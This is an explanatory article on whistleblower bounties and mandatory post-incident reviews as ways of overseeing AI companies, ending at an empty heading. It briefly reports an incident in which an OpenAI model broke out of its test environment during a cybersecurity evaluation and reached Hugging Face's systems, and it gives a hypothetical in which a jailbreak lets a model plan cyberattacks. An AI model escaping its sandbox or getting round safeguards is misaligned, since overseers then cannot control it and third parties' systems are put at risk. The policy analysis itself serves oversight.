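# Whistleblower bounties and mandatory post-crisis reviews in AI companies: design and evidence

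## What are whistleblower bounties and mandatory post-crisis reviews?

A whistleblower bounty is money that an authority pays to an insider whose report of wrongdoing leads to a result, usually a fine. A mandatory post-crisis review is a legally required investigation after a serious incident, meant to find out why it happened and to make the organisation change whatever allowed it. Financial regulators have paid bounties for years, and air-crash investigations are a familiar example of mandatory reviews. Each idea now has advocates who want to apply it to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

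A whistleblower bounty gives somebody inside a company a reason to reveal a problem the company is hiding, ideally before anyone gets hurt. A mandatory post-crisis review starts after something has gone wrong and is meant to keep it from happening again.

### What a bounty pays for

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets, runs the whistleblower scheme that several newer proposals draw on. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the fines, repayments and forfeitures that result from the tip. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) suggests a similar share for a future AI scheme. By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold,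 2025). That averages about $5 million each, though a few very large awards could account for much of the average.

An older American variant, qui tam, lets the insider sue on the government's behalf. Under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, insiders who sue collect 15 to 30 percent of the recovery. That figure comes from a hostile opinion piece, Mondaq's *New Whistleblower Rules Encourage A Nation Of Paid Informants*, which complains that American enforcement has drifted from protecting people who report wrongdoing towards "a formal market in enforcement leads".

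Protecting whistleblowers is different from paying them, though people often confuse the two. Whistleblower protection forbids an employer to punish someone for a report and gives that person a remedy if the employer does so anyway. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) list the remedies that a good AI statute should contain: back pay, lost equity, lawyers' fees, compensation for pain and suffering, and quick court orders to stop the retaliation. The list doesn't include a reward. They want back pay doubled, which would more than cover the loss, but a whistleblower would receive it only if the employer had retaliated.

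A settlement also differs from a bounty, though a newspaper may well call both a whistleblower payout. When a dismissed whistleblower sues and the company pays to end the case, the money comes from the employer and the amount depends largely on the harm to her. She can receive it even if no regulator acted on her report. A bounty depends on what the report achieved, so a whistleblower whose employer treated her properly and then paid a large fine would get the bounty but have no claim for retaliation.

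A bug bounty is different again, as a hypothetical from Bullock and Arnold shows. A company's routine safety evaluation finds that, with a little jailbreaking (wording requests to get round the model's safeguards), its new model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could do tens of millions of dollars of damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company is in a hurry because rivals are releasing models. It adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could circumvent, and publicly misrepresents the test results.

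An outside researcher who found that jailbreak could report it to a programme like the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March, which accepts reports of abuse and safety risks even if they don't qualify as conventional security vulnerabilities. OpenAI uses the programme to invite reports of flaws it wants to know about. The company in the hypothetical already knows about the flaw and is hiding its own conduct, and a bug bounty offers nothing to an employee who reports that conduct.

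### What a review asks

Suppose now that the company releases the model and, some months later, somebody uses it to attack a power grid.

An incident report notifies an authority that something serious has happened. It may be due within hours or days, and the company usually has to write it before anyone understands why the incident happened. Prosecutors may open a criminal investigation to determine whether a particular person or firm committed an offence. If they conclude that nobody did, they can close the case without exploring the causes. An audit doesn't require an incident. An auditor compares a company's practice with some standard, often on a fixed schedule, and can pass the company even if the standard doesn't cover the problem that later occurs.

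In a post-incident review, investigators work backwards from the attack to find out why the safeguards failed, who judged them adequate and on what evidence, and why staff doubts did not delay the release. Engineers call this root-cause analysis. It produces a list of corrective actions, each with an owner and a deadline. Companies often run such reviews voluntarily. A mandatory review is one that the law requires, whether or not management wants it. A stronger law would also specify who conducts the review and who can read it.

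American politicians have so far shown more interest in reporting than in reviews. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a call for mandatory AI incident reporting from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, and a new caucus in the House of Representatives that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents. The caucus's work would be closer to a review, but it would rely on members' contacts in industry and government rather than on a power to demand documents.

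### What prompted the proposals

AI whistleblowing became a public subject through a contract that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. Vox published its terms in May 2024. Kelsey Piper, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, wrote that the agreement barred them for life from criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned.

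Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, refused. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at stake at about $2 million. He wrote on the web forum LessWrong that it would probably have been at least 85 percent of his family's net worth, and confirmed when asked that this left them with the other 15 percent. He had no particular disclosure in mind but wanted to remain free to criticise the company later.

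It is clearer that Kokotajlo risked the money than that he lost it. Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never used the clause and that he had not known about it. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. But Kokotajlo had to decide before any of this happened, and the next person in his position would also have to decide before receiving such assurances.

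Commenters in the LessWrong thread also debated a small, private version of a bounty. simeon_c proposed that donors repay part of what Kokotajlo had given up, to reward him and encourage others to refuse such agreements. Another commenter thought the money would do more good in a lawsuit, because a precedent against the clause would cover every former employee, including those who would never hear of a donors' fund, and would not let OpenAI benefit from its bad behaviour. Legislators face the same choice between paying people for the risk they take and removing the risk.

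*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, June 2024) is an open letter signed by eleven current or former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to promise not to punish people who went public after that had failed. They did not ask for payment, and they addressed the companies rather than Congress.

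In the best known of the 2026 AI incidents, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

### The argument for both

Put as premises, the case runs roughly like this:

1. Employees see a dangerous capability or a neglected safeguard before anyone else does.
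2. Regulators and the public mostly cannot see it unless someone inside tells them.
3. The employee who tells them may lose a job, equity and perhaps a career, while the benefit goes to everybody else.
4. A company that investigates its own failure has reasons to find little, because its findings can cost it customers and lawsuits.

If employees know the most about a company's problems and have the most to lose by reporting them, too few will report them, and someone should either reduce those losses or compensate employees for them. If companies also have reasons to avoid examining their own failures, voluntary reviews will tend to be shallow, and the law should require thorough ones.

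Insiders see more than outsiders. Ganz and Koch cite figures from other industries in which whistleblowers expose 40 percent of fraud, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. Employees' advantage is probably larger in AI than these figures suggest, because fraud leaves a trail in the accounts, while an unreleased model leaves none that an outsider can follow.

How much outsiders can learn about AI risks depends on the law. Bullock and Arnold list other ways for a government to learn of these risks, such as testing before release, third-party audits and reporting of harmful events, and observe that as of mid-2025 the United States had made hardly any of them mandatory. Each such duty that a legislature adds slightly weakens the premise that outsiders know little. Bullock and Arnold answer that the SEC still depends on tips in a market it has regulated closely for decades.

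Beri and Baker have the most systematic evidence on what insiders lose by blowing the whistle. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, dating from 1978 to 2020, and coded dozens of features of each. Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67 percent of cases, and careers suffered in 43 to 57 percent (the ranges reflect missing information). Four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats. Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample is small and contains only people famous enough to appear on a list. Such lists leave out reports that managers resolved quickly and quietly, so the true rate of retaliation could be a good deal lower.

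AI employees could also lose equity, which makes up much of their pay. Ganz and Koch quote self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Many AI employees could also lose their US visas, which depend on the job.

For now, the claim that companies investigate themselves badly rests more on incentives than on data. Signatories of the 2024 letter asserted that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that special corporate structures would not change this. Beri and Baker's cases offer some indirect support: half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, but more than 80 percent of last reports went outside, as one would expect if internal reporting had disappointed people. However, these cases may overrepresent failures of internal reporting, because complaints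 that a company resolves internally are the least likely to become famous.

A bounty alone might not be enough. In at least 67 percent of the cases in the same sample, the organisation had been the subject of whistleblowing before, and in at least 53 percent it was again later. Perhaps exposure and a fine often leave the causes in place, which would be an argument for adding a review. Or the repetition may just reflect the organisations' size, since the median one had around 38,000 employees and many unrelated things could go wrong in it.

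None of this quite shows that insiders should be paid for what they lose. Bullock and Arnold argue for protection, in good part because it requires so little of a company, which complies simply by not retaliating. Beri and Baker want both protection and payments. At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers in their sample appeared to act partly for moral reasons, and money played a role in only 27 percent of cases. These figures are weak evidence that bounties are unnecessary, because rewards were rarely available in these cases and the sample includes only people who came forward, whereas bounties are meant to persuade the colleagues who knew and kept quiet.

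If a bounty pays 10 to 30 percent of the penalty, the penalty would have to be about $7 million to $20 million to replace $2 million of equity. An employee who thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance of any penalty would need it to be ten times larger, about $70 million to $200 million, to break even on average.

### Dangers that break no law

A bounty paid as a share of a penalty requires a penalty, and there might not be one for many of the dangers that AI employees worry about. The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that ordinary whistleblower law "focus[es] on illegal activity", while many of the risks that concerned them were "not yet regulated". In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, a company knowingly releases a model that can cripple infrastructure and misdescribes its tests, yet whether the company has broken the law is still highly uncertain. After a disaster, an enterprising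 prosecutor might find a charge that holds up in court.

This already weakens protection for whistleblowers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that general state laws against retaliation may protect whistleblowers, but only if they report conduct that violates some other law. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, protects safety warnings, but only about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

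Legislators can fix this by changing which reports the law protects. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports that a company failed to respond to a serious danger, whether or not the danger is illegal. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as still pending in November.

The same repair does not work for a bounty calculated as a share of the sanction, because there must first be a sanction, which requires a breach of some rule. Protection requires only a report and an act of retaliation. The engineer in the hypothetical might therefore keep her job under a well-drafted protection law and still receive no reward. Beri and Baker present their proposed office as a means of uncovering noncompliance with AI regulations, so it too is limited to what those regulations cover.

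A review avoids this difficulty because an incident can trigger it whether or not anyone broke a law. But it can't begin until there has been an incident or at least a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but didn't.

No bounty scheme written for AI safety appears to be in force at the end of 2026. The closest schemes all reward reports of breaches of other laws. In the US Congress, the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would reward people who report illegal exports, especially of advanced AI chips. The bill copies the SEC's scheme and would fund rewards from violators' penalties, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief* on it. The Senate had passed the bill by June 2026, and it was then pending in the House, according to a law firm's page, whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026).

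California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy (2026), is sponsoring AB 2021, a bill that combines an award programme with separate provisions against retaliation. Whistleblowers would receive 15 to 33 percent of the fines. Although the awards would cover only violations of privacy law, the bill draws on the recommendations of a state working group on frontier AI models (Mondaq, *CalPrivacy Supports Bill Providing First-Of-Its-Kind Incentives And Protections For Privacy Whistleblowers*). The last action listed in LegiScan's *CA AB2021* (2026) is a referral to two committees on 2 March.

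The general schemes can also cover an AI company if its misconduct breaks the laws they help enforce. For instance, a whistleblower could report a company to the SEC for lying to investors about its AI. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) advises the law firm's clients to prepare for such reports, even though awards have fallen recently. In 2024, whistleblowers wrote to the SEC chair that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up any whistleblower compensation, according to *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* (Luskin, 2025). OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

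## How does a bounty scheme decide who is paid, how much and when?

Suppose an engineer at an AI company discovers that her employer told investors a model had passed safety tests it had failed, and she reports this to the SEC. If the case ends some years later with the company paying $20 million, her award of 10 to 30 percent would be between $2 million and $6 million.

*Payment of awards*, in the Code of Federal Regulations (the official compilation of American agencies' rules), sets four conditions for paying a whistleblower, and an accurate report can fail any of them. The whistleblower must give the SEC information voluntarily, the information must be original, it must lead to a successful enforcement action, and the SEC must obtain sanctions of more than $1 million.

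### Filing the tip

The engineer files online or on a paper form and declares under penalty of perjury that her information is true as far as she knows. Telling a newspaper or another agency isn't enough unless she also reports to the SEC in time, as SEC staff explain in *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024).

A whistleblower who wants to stay anonymous needs a lawyer to file for her. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for submitting original information* (2024), the lawyer must certify that they have verified her identity and reviewed a form she has signed. If the SEC suspects her of lying and asks for the form, the lawyer must hand it over within seven days. She has to give the SEC her name before it pays her. The SEC keeps her name confidential where it can, but may have to disclose it to the defendant in litigation and may pass it to prosecutors or other regulators.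 In a small team, the contents of the tip could identify her anyway.

Whether a whistleblower has come forward "voluntarily" depends mostly on timing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Other definitions*, she must do so before the SEC, Congress or certain other authorities ask her about the subject. If she receives an investigator's letter first, she can't claim an award for answering it, even if nobody could have compelled her to answer. An engineer who waits to see whether the regulator will find the problem on its own may therefore lose her eligibility.

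To count as original, the information has to come from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis, not just repeat a news story, and the SEC must not already have it from someone else. If the SEC already has some of the information, it can still credit her for facts that materially add to it. The rules also exclude most information from conversations covered by lawyer-client privilege and, with some exceptions, what compliance staff and internal investigators learn through their work.

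### From tip to sanction

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025, about 12,000 of them from two individuals. Staff look for tips that are specific, credible and timely. They are more likely to pursue one that names the people involved, gives examples of particular transactions or points to documents the public can't see, so the engineer's copy of the failed test results would help. After sending her tip, she may hear nothing for a long time, because the SEC investigates confidentially and generally won't confirm that an investigation exists.

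A whistleblower's tip "leads to" enforcement if it makes the SEC open an investigation, reopen a closed one or pursue a new line of inquiry, and the SEC then wins a case based at least partly on the conduct she reported. If the SEC was already investigating that conduct, the test is stricter, and her information must have contributed significantly to the case's success. The SEC denies claims where the enforcement staff never received the claimant's information or did not use it, even if the information was true and the company pays a penalty.

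### Reporting to the company first

The engineer can go straight to the SEC, but its rules give her reasons to tell her employer first. If she reports internally and then files the same information with the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her tip as having arrived on the day she told the company, so a colleague who files in the meantime doesn't get ahead of her. If the company investigates because of her report and gives its findings to the SEC, she gets credit for everything it found. The SEC may also raise her award percentage for using the internal channel.

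If she files on day 130, she can still claim on ordinary terms, but the SEC dates her report from that day, and someone else may have reported first.

An internal report can shrink the sanction, though, because it gives the company a chance to report itself, and regulators are often more lenient with companies that do. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for determining amount of award*, the SEC may raise a whistleblower's share if it reduced the sanction because the company reported itself after her internal report. But the SEC can't raise the share above 30 percent, or pay anything if the sanctions total $1 million or less.

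### Whistleblowers who took part

The SEC could still pay the engineer if she had drafted one of the misleading slides herself, but it might lower her percentage depending on how senior she was, whether she knew the statements were false and whether she made money from them. The SEC reduced four awards in fiscal 2025 because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. A criminal conviction related to the case would rule out an award.

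People who directed the misconduct face a stricter rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Awards to whistleblowers who engage in culpable conduct* excludes from the award calculation any sanction the whistleblower has to pay, and any sanction on a company whose liability is based substantially on what the whistleblower directed, planned or initiated. If the whistleblower were the executive who designed the whole deception, the $20 million would probably be excluded and there would be no award.

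### Claim, amount, payment and appeal

After the SEC wins a case, the engineer has to claim an award. The SEC posts a notice online for each action with sanctions above $1 million, and she then has 90 days to file her claim. Staff may alert her to the notice as a courtesy, but she is responsible for watching for it. Once all appeals in the underlying case are over, staff evaluate the claim and send her a preliminary decision, which she has 60 days to contest.

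The main considerations in setting the percentage are:

- how significant her information was and how much she helped the investigators;
- how much the SEC wants to deter this kind of violation, which depends partly on the harm to investors;
- whether she used the company's internal channel or obstructed it;
- whether she took part in the violation;
- whether she delayed unreasonably before reporting.

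A whistleblower who delays reporting because she is worried about her career risks a smaller award. In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards for delay, four for culpability and none for obstructing an internal reporting channel.

In smaller cases, where the largest possible award is $5 million or less, the rules create a presumption that the whistleblower gets the full 30 percent if nothing counts against her. That covers collections of up to about $16.7 million, so the $20 million case falls just outside. A $16 million sanction would therefore normally bring her $4.8 million, more than the $4 million she would get from 20 percent of $20 million. The SEC can correct this anomaly because it may consider the dollar amount to increase an award, though never to reduce one.

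All these percentages apply to the money the SEC and other authorities collect. If the company goes bankrupt after paying $8 million of the $20 million, she can receive at most $2.4 million. In one fiscal 2025 case, the SEC granted an award to a whistleblower who had identified key witnesses and saved staff a lot of time, but paid nothing because it had not yet collected any money. If several whistleblowers qualify, they divide a single award of 10 to 30 percent among them.

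The SEC pays awards from a fund that Congress set up and that is financed by sanctions on violators, so it takes nothing from compensation for harmed investors. In fiscal 2025 it granted just over $60 million in awards but paid out about $170 million, presumably mostly for awards it had granted earlier.

If the SEC refuses her an award, the engineer can appeal to a federal appeals court within 30 days of the final decision. If it grants one, she cannot appeal the amount as long as the SEC based it on the permitted factors and kept it within the 10 to 30 percent range. In the $20 million case, that range is $2 million to $6 million, so an award she cannot appeal could be up to $4 million below the maximum.

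### When the insider can sue

The SEC scheme depends on the SEC choosing to bring a case. Under the False Claims Act, the insider starts the lawsuit herself. She files it under seal, so the company doesn't see it while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If the department declines, she can continue alone.

The whistleblower's share depends largely on whether the government joins the case. *How Do Whistleblower Rewards Work Under The False Claims Act?* (Barba, 2025) gives the ranges as 15 to 25 percent if it joins and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't. From a $20 million recovery, she would get $3 million to $5 million with the government's help, or $5 million to $6 million without it. Courts can triple the damages, so a $20 million recovery could come from a fraud that cost the government less than $7 million.

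The largest reward Barba lists is about $266.4 million, or 29.6 percent of a $900 million settlement with the drug company Biogen in 2022. A whistleblower can receive a share that large only if the government does not join the lawsuit.

The extra percentage compensates for considerable risk. An insider who continues alone needs lawyers willing to fight a company for years, and they may hesitate if the government has just reviewed the evidence and declined to take the case. Courts can also cut or eliminate the share of someone who planned the fraud or was convicted over it. The engineer could not use the Act at all, because her employer lied to private investors rather than to the government.

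### When prosecutors decide

The Justice Department's Criminal Division opened a Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program on 1 August 2024. At launch it covered corruption, certain crimes involving financial institutions, and fraud against private health insurers. In *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks on New Corporate Whistleblower Awards*, Monaco explained that existing schemes left gaps because the SEC and similar agencies pay only for violations within their own jurisdictions. The pilot was to last three years, and the department widened it in May 2025, according to whistleblower.law's *DOJ Corporate Whistleblower Program*.

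The Justice Department pays awards from forfeitures, which are criminal proceeds the government confiscates. The forfeiture must exceed $1 million. EIN Presswire's *DOJ Launches Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* gives the limits as up to 30 percent of the first $100 million and up to 5 percent of the next $400 million, for a maximum of $50 million. There is no minimum, and the department has sole discretion over awards. An award from a $20 million forfeiture could therefore be anything from nothing to $6 million.

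People who took part in the wrongdoing do worse under the Department of Justice's pilot than under the SEC's rules. Mondaq's *Understanding The Risk vs. Reward Of Department Of Justice's Corporate Criminal Whistleblower* describes an exclusion for anyone "directing, planning, initiating, or knowingly profiting from" the crime, with an exception for people who were plainly among the least culpable. Employees paid largely in equity might reasonably worry that "knowingly profiting" covers them if they knew about a crime that raised the share price.

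The pilot also uses a 120-day period for internal reports, and here it applies to both the employee and the company. An employee who tells the company first stays eligible for an award if she goes to the department within 120 days. The company may be able to avoid prosecution if it reports the misconduct to the department within 120 days of her internal report and before the department contacts it. This encourages companies to take internal reports seriously, but early self-reporting could also reduce the amount forfeited.

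### When payment comes at the charging stage

On 20 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, which pays $10,000 to $30,000 once prosecutors have obtained and unsealed criminal charges, even if nobody is convicted or pays a fine. According to The Legal 500's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Program Paying Up To $30,000 For Tips* (2026), there is no minimum loss, so a tip about a failed fraud can qualify. The programme covers only health-care fraud and fraud on benefits and other programmes run by eight federal agencies, so the engineer's report about misled investors would not qualify.

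The Department of Justice wants to give whistleblowers a quicker and more predictable reward. They can still claim a larger award later from another scheme if the case produces a big penalty (A&O Shearman, *DOJ Launches Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program Offering Up-Front Rewards At Charging Stage*, 2026). The Treasury has committed $25 million, enough for about 830 awards at the top rate if none is spent on administration.

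Whistleblowers may find the scheme less predictable than the department hopes, because President Trump has described terms that differ from the published ones. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will compensate fraud whistleblowers* (2026) reports his announcement that whistleblowers would receive 1 percent of the fraud they reported, without a limit, and that he would personally decide who deserved it. On a $20 million fraud, that would be $200,000, nearly seven times the published maximum. The published terms contain no percentage, leave the decision to the department and allow no appeal, so a whistleblower would have little basis to sue for the difference.

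### A Canadian variation

Canada's largest securities regulator, the Ontario Securities Commission, opened its own scheme in 2016. It offers 5 to 15 percent of sanctions of at least C$1 million, half the American rates, and caps awards at C$5 million. The commission can pay up to C$1.5 million even if it never collects the sanction, so the whistleblower carries less of the risk that the company runs out of money.

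Here is how the schemes compare if the authorities collect 20 million in local currency and the tip falls within each scheme's subject:

| Scheme | What must happen before payment | Award |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Sanction above $1 million, appeals finished, money collected | $2 million to $6 million |
| False Claims Act, government joins | Judgment or settlement | $3 million to $5 million |
| False Claims Act, insider alone | Judgment or settlement | $5 million to $6 million |
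| Justice Department corporate pilot | Forfeiture above $1 million | Nothing to $6 million |
| Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program | Criminal charges unsealed | $10,000 to $30,000, if the department agrees |
| Ontario | Sanction of at least C$1 million | C$1 million to C$3 million |

### The insider's decision

None of these figures is what the engineer should expect when she decides whether to report, because she may get no award at all. Her decision can be put as an inequality. She should report if

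**p × s × F + M > q × L**

where *p* is the chance that she gets an award, *s* is her share, *F* is the sanction collected, *M* is the value she places on doing the right thing (expressed in dollars), *q* is the chance of retaliation and *L* is what retaliation would cost her.

If *F* is $20 million and *s* is 20 percent, the award is $4 million. If *L* is the $2 million of equity that Kokotajlo stood to lose and *q* is 60 percent, the expected loss is $1.2 million. That value of *q* is in line with Beri and Baker's famous cases, so it is probably on the high side. If the engineer cared only about money, she would need at least a 30 percent chance of an award to break even. She would need a 60 percent chance if *s* were 10 percent, and a 20 percent chance if *s* were 30 percent.

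Her chance of an award is hard to estimate. Leaving aside the two prolific senders, the SEC received about 15,000 tips in fiscal 2025 and gave awards to 48 people, about one for every 310 tips. But most of those awards must have been for earlier years' tips, and an engineer with documents should do far better than the average sender. Of the people whose claims the SEC finally decided that year, 48 received awards and 275 did not, so about 15 percent succeeded. That figure includes some hopeless claims but leaves out everyone whose tip never led to a sanction. At 15 percent, the expected award is $600,000, and *M* has to equal the remaining $600,000.

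The regulator can also change *p* without changing any rules. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC refused all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of its 2026 fiscal year. The outlet campaigns for whistleblowers, and one quarter is a short period, but a prospective whistleblower who read the headline might well have lowered her estimate of *p*.

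### How the rules change the calculation

Every condition for payment lowers *p*. The $1 million threshold rules out small cases, the originality test rules out people who report second, and excluding participants reduces *p* to zero for some of the people who know most. Qui tam raises *p* for an insider with a strong case that the government doesn't want to pursue, but it also burdens the insider with years of litigation, which the inequality leaves out.

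A guaranteed minimum matters to a cautious insider. Someone who meets all the SEC's conditions knows that *s* will be at least 10 percent. In the corporate pilot, *s* could be zero, so she might heavily discount the advertised 30 percent. Ontario bases awards on sanctions imposed, up to its lower cap, which protects her against a small *F* when the company can't pay.

Delay makes the award worth less, while retaliation can start the week after the report. If the engineer's $4 million arrives after six years and she discounts future money at 5 percent a year, it is worth about $3 million to her now, and her break-even chance of receiving it rises from 30 to 40 percent. Paying when charges are brought reduces this problem, but a $30,000 award, even if certain, would cover only 2.5 percent of her expected loss of $1.2 million.

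The same programme could easily sway someone with less to lose. Retaliation might cost a hospice billing clerk, for example, $20,000 in wages before she found another job. If she thinks retaliation is as likely as the engineer does, her expected loss is $12,000. An even chance of a $20,000 award is worth $10,000, so a modest sense of duty would be enough to persuade her to report.

Anonymous filing lowers *q*. Internal reporting may raise it, because the employer then knows who complained, and this weakens the 120-day rules' incentive to report internally. An engineer who expects a hostile reaction may prefer to go straight to the SEC through a lawyer, even for a slightly lower percentage.

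Whistleblower protection reduces the expected loss on the right-hand side, either by making retaliation less likely or by repaying some of the loss. Halving the engineer's expected loss would save her $600,000. A legislature would have to raise her chance of a $4 million award by 15 percentage points to give her the same benefit through the bounty.

*M* is mostly outside a legislature's control, but it depends partly on whether the insider thinks anyone will act on her report. An insider who mainly wants the company to stop may get little reassurance from a scheme whose staff can't tell her whether they have opened an investigation.

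## Do bounties uncover and deter more misconduct?

If insiders weigh an award against what they stand to lose, a larger award should persuade more of them to report. The best studies, all about fraud, suggest that larger awards increase reporting modestly. Some evidence also suggests that companies commit less fraud when their employees could earn a bounty. It relies on statistical scores calculated from company accounts, because nobody can count the frauds that managers decided against.

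A bounty can bring more reports, better reports, larger or faster enforcement, and less misconduct, but it can easily achieve one of these without the others. An agency might receive twice as many tips and find most of them useless, or receive excellent tips and have too few staff to pursue them. Companies might pay larger fines but treat them as a cost of doing business. If a bounty deterred enough misconduct, insiders would eventually have less to report, so a fall in tips could mean the bounty was working.

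### More reports

Comparing industries where insiders can earn a bounty with industries where they can't may not isolate the bounty's effect, because the industries differ in many other ways. Hospitals bill government health programmes, so their employees can often sue under the False Claims Act, while employees of a clothing retailer mostly cannot. But hospitals and retailers also differ in how much paperwork their frauds leave behind and how closely inspectors watch them.

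Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, avoided this problem by using three federal appeals-court decisions, issued at different times, that made qui tam suits more valuable to whistleblowers. The decisions strengthened whistleblowers' position in settlement talks or raised the damages or penalties available. Each American federal appeals court sets rules that bind the district courts in its own region, so districts outside those regions kept the old rules.

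Dey and colleagues used more than 5,000 whistleblower suits filed between 1994 and 2012. They compared how the suits changed in the affected districts with how they changed elsewhere over the same period. This difference-in-differences design removes nationwide trends, such as growth in government spending. Appeals courts assign cases to three randomly selected judges, so a local surge in fraud is unlikely to have caused the decisions.

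After the decisions, whistleblowers filed 6.9 percent more suits in the affected districts than they otherwise would have.

This is the effect of improving an existing bounty. Introducing one where insiders previously got nothing, as a legislature would do for AI safety, might have a much larger effect, but the study can't show how much. It also leaves out complaints that employees made only to their employers, because those never reached a court.

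In laboratory experiments, too, financial rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing, according to a 2023 literature review by Wallmeier that Beri and Baker cite. However, participants in an experiment don't risk their careers.

The number of tips the SEC receives is a poor guide to how many insiders its bounty persuades to report. Tips rose 8 percent, from 24,980 in fiscal 2024 to about 27,000 in fiscal 2025. But the SEC says two senders submitted over 14,000 of the 2024 tips. Excluding those senders, the number rose by more than a third, from under 11,000 to about 15,000. The SEC offered the same award percentages in both years, so something other than the size of the bounty must explain most of the increase.

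AI may have made tips easier to write or given people more to write about. Lawyers for whistleblowers say AI is leading to a surge of tips, according to *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026), though these lawyers benefit if more people come forward.

Few of the tips resemble the one the engineer in the earlier example would send. Whistleblowers labelled 28 percent of the 2025 tips as market manipulation and 27 percent as fraudulent investment offerings. Only 11 percent concerned corporate disclosures and financial statements, the category that would probably cover a company lying to investors about its safety tests.

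### Better reports

A larger reward might attract weaker cases, since people with poor evidence would have more reason to sue. Dey and colleagues checked this by looking at what the Justice Department did with the suits.

The department investigated the average suit in the affected districts for 36.5 percent longer. Dey and colleagues interpret this as a sign of better information, because the department tends to dismiss hopeless suits early and spend longer on suits it thinks it can win. But the extra suits might have lengthened the queue, or the new cases might have been more complicated.

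Their other two results are more convincing. The share of suits that the department joined rose by 3.2 percent, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by 3 percent. If the additional suits had been mostly meritless, both shares should have fallen.

The higher settlement rate may not mean that the extra suits were stronger, though. An earlier version of the study, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), reported that only 30 percent of suits settled. If the rate rose by three percentage points, 100 suits with 30 settlements became about 107 suits with about 35 settlements. For the extra suits alone to explain the increase, five of the seven would have had to settle, more than double the usual rate. More likely, some of the increase came from suits that whistleblowers would have filed anyway. The court decisions strengthened whistleblowers'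 position in settlement talks, which could produce more settlements without better evidence.

In 2019 the same researchers worried that the low settlement rate meant bounties were attracting many meritless allegations. By 2021 they concluded that larger incentives did not mainly produce meritless suits. Both views could be right if many suits are weak but the additional suits that a larger reward attracts are no weaker than the rest.

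Larger rewards also did not lead more people to skip internal reporting. About half of the whistleblowers had told their employer before contacting the authorities, and Dey and colleagues found no drop in that share after the court decisions.

### Larger or faster enforcement

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2017) concludes that whistleblowers are a valuable source of information for regulators who investigate and prosecute misleading financial reports. This supports part of the argument for bounties, but it doesn't establish that paying for insiders' information produces more of it.

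Comparisons of cases with and without a whistleblower are also weak because insiders may be more willing to report large, blatant frauds, which would attract heavy penalties anyway. Researchers also can't see most tips, because regulators keep them confidential. Dey and colleagues note that earlier studies, including the one by Call and colleagues, relied mainly on press reports and on records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, a federal agency that handles many retaliation complaints. Both sources probably miss insiders who reported quietly and kept their jobs.

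The SEC's report to Congress describes cases in which a tip clearly helped. In fiscal 2025 the agency awarded about $2 million to a whistleblower whose information prompted staff to open an investigation and alerted them to a possible ongoing investment fraud. It awarded about $12 million to a group whose information widened both an investigation and the resulting charges. Members of the group met enforcement staff many times, and some suffered hardship because they had reported. The SEC chose which cases to include, so they don't show how much a typical tip helps.

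The evidence that bounties speed up enforcement is weaker. In the False Claims Act study, larger rewards were associated with longer investigations, although a good tip can save investigators months of searching.

### What the SEC's totals can show

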